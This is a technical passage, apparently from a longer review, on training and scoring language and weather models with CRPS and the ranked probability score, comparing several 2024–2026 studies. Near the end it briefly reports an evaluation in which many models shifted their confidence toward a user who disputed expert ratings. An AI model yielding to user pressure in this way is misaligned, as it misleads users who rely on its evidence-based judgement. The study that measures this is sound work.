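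Weather forecasters have dealt with the same bias when training neural networks. AIFS-CRPS, introduced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in 2024, and Google DeepMind's FGN, from 2025, both produce a set of forecasts by feeding different random noise into a network. Training minimises the CRPS of a small set of forecasts against the actual weather.

FGN uses the corrected CRPS with only two forecasts at a time. Without the correction, FGN would score best by drawing both forecasts from the middle half of the true distribution, and its 90% interval would then contain only 45% of outcomes.

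The corrected loss is zero whenever all but one of the forecasts in a set are exactly right, however wrong the remaining one is. To remove this weakness, AIFS-CRPS uses an "almost fair" score, which gives the corrected version a weight of 95% and the uncorrected version 5%. In a set of four, this would lower the best forecast's coverage only slightly, from 90% to 88.9%.

AIFS-CRPS beat the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times up to about two weeks, which shows that CRPS can train a very good forecaster. Two differences limit the comparison with language models. A weather network's output is a smooth function of its parameters and the noise, so CRPS can be differentiated through the sampled forecasts, whereas a language model samples discrete tokens, so Park and colleagues have to use reinforcement learning. And unlike a language model, which supplies a probability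 for every number it can write, a weather network of this kind doesn't supply a probability for each possible forecast, so the log score isn't readily available as an alternative to CRPS.

### Exact cumulative probabilities from digits

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, use those probabilities to compute CRPS without sampling answers. They make the model write every number with the same number of digits, adding leading zeros where necessary. The numbers up to 237 then fall into three groups: those that start with 0 or 1, those that start with 20, 21 or 22, and those from 230 to 237.

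Suppose the model gives a first digit below 2 a probability of 0.3 and a first digit of 2 a probability of 0.5. After 2, it gives a second digit below 3 a probability of 0.4 and a second digit of 3 a probability of 0.2. After 23, it gives a final digit of 7 or less a probability of 0.9. The cumulative probability at 237 is then

0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.59.

All these probabilities come from running the model once on the digits of 237. The resulting CRPS is exact and differentiable, so a developer can reduce it by gradient descent, as with cross-entropy.

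Computing the full CRPS would require one such run for every threshold. Yan and colleagues instead draw a few thresholds at random and weight them to account for the thresholds left out. This adds noise but no bias, because the choice of thresholds doesn't depend on the model and the squared error at each one is exact. The method doesn't need to correct for pairs of samples or standardise a group of rewards.

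Yan and colleagues compared this method with cross-entropy and with a third method, which applied the log score instead of the squared error at each threshold. They used an artificial task in which the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, received a number between −1 and 1 and had to predict another, drawn from a two-peaked distribution that depended on the input. The model could write any of 10,000 values. They trained it on 8,000 examples, each with an exact answer, and repeated the training three times per method. For every method, they kept the version of the model with the lowest CRPS on validation data.

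| Training loss | Test CRPS | Squared error of cumulative probabilities (× 1,000) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.2165 | 3.40 | 7.84 |
| CRPS at two thresholds | 0.2197 | 5.78 | 8.16 |
| Log score at two thresholds | 0.2219 | 6.86 | 8.18 |

Training with the local loss therefore gave a lower CRPS, the distance-sensitive measure, than training with CRPS itself. The difference is only 1.5%, but most of the CRPS comes from randomness in the answers that no model could predict. The third column excludes this part and gives the expected CRPS that a better forecast could have avoided. That was 70% larger after CRPS training than after training with the local loss.

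Cross-entropy also learned faster. Its best versions came after 750 to 800 updates, while those for CRPS came after 1,900 to 2,050.

Each CRPS update used 2 of the 9,999 thresholds per example, whereas cross-entropy trained the model on all four digits of the answer, so the result doesn't show how CRPS would perform with every threshold included. It would probably still do somewhat worse, because minimizing CRPS takes more data than maximizing likelihood when a model can express the right distribution, as this one probably could. Yan and colleagues also used the same untuned learning rate for all the methods.

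Their main purpose was to train on incomplete answers, such as "more than 10 milliseconds" for a program that was stopped early. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability the model gives to values that fit the answer. This is a log score for the range, and it gives no extra credit for values close to that range. On kernel latencies, with 45% of the training answers cut off in this way, training with this loss gave a test CRPS of 0.0878 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.0980 for cross-entropy training on only the exact answers. A local score again produced good results on CRPS, though the comparison included no model trained on CRPS.

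### Why the two experiments differ

Park and colleagues found that a CRPS reward beat cross-entropy, and Yan and colleagues found that cross-entropy beat a CRPS loss. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measured. On kernel latency, Park and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.66 for the CRPS reward and 0.61 for cross-entropy, but they calculated these from averages of 32 samples, and a model can rank programs well even if its probabilities are wrong. When they measured CRPS on the same task, cross-entropy had the better (lower) score, 0.307 against 0.339.

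Park and colleagues attribute this result to a few difficult programs. Their CRPS-trained model gave narrower forecasts and did better on most programs, but it had large losses on some with unusual latencies. With the worst 2% left out, it did slightly better overall. The result still matters, because forecasts that are too narrow would produce large errors on unusual cases.

The CRPS reward gave a better CRPS on the other four tasks, by about 9% on solubility and hydration energy and about 1% on the other two. Several differences between the experiments could account for this. Yan and colleagues used CRPS as a direct loss on a pretrained model, while Park and colleagues used reinforcement learning on an instruction-tuned one. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025), which supports using cross-entropy on digits to predict numbers, had left the effect of reward-based training open.

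The tasks also differ. In the artificial task, the model had thousands of examples of a simple relationship between two numbers, and both conditions favour the log score. Predicting a molecule's properties from its formula is much harder, and the model may not come close to the right distribution. A score that credits near misses could then be more useful. However, the log-score variant's result on hydration energy suggests that much of the gain on that property came from training on groups of samples.

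Comparing the exact CRPS loss, the corrected group reward and cross-entropy on the same tasks would separate these explanations. The tasks would need a common scale, because the average CRPS gives most weight to quantities with large errors.

### Ordered ratings

Language models also choose from ordered categories, for example when they grade an answer from 1 to 5. The ranked probability score (RPS) suits these tasks, but there is little evidence on training language models with it.

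In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) trained a model based on Qwen3-8B to judge which level of a written grading scheme a response meets. The model compares the response with the description of each level and assigns each level a probability. The loss is cross-entropy plus RPS. RPS is usually much smaller, so they continually adjusted its weight to keep the two contributions about equal. Both scores are strictly proper, so at any given weight their sum doesn't reward hedging.

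On schemes it had not seen in training, the model chose the right level 75.4% of the time and was within one level 97.6% of the time. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 49.8% and 88.4%. But Paramasivam and Rajkumar did not train a version without RPS, so the improvement might come entirely from cross-entropy and the training data. They also measured only accuracy, ranking and speed, so their results don't show whether RPS made the probabilities better calibrated.

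Others have used the order of ratings without RPS. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models, which score a language model's responses, on human ratings of how much better one response is than another. The reward model produces one number, and learned thresholds divide the number line into ratings. Two of the paper's three methods use the log score of the correct rating, so they are local even though the model uses the order. The third penalises the model at each threshold where its number is on the wrong side or too close. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to give a full distribution over ordered ratings, which RPS could score.

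So far, researchers have used these scores more to test language models than to train them. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) used RPS to test how well 19 models reproduced experts' confidence, from low to very high, in 770 claims about the climate. When a user disputed the experts' rating, many models moved towards the user's rating, and RPS showed how far they moved as well as how often they were wrong. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) used CRPS to test models' forecasts of statistics such as average salaries in particular groups of jobs. For a set of statistics about jobs, the CRPS of OpenAI's o4-mini was 2.4 times that of a simple estimate from five data points.
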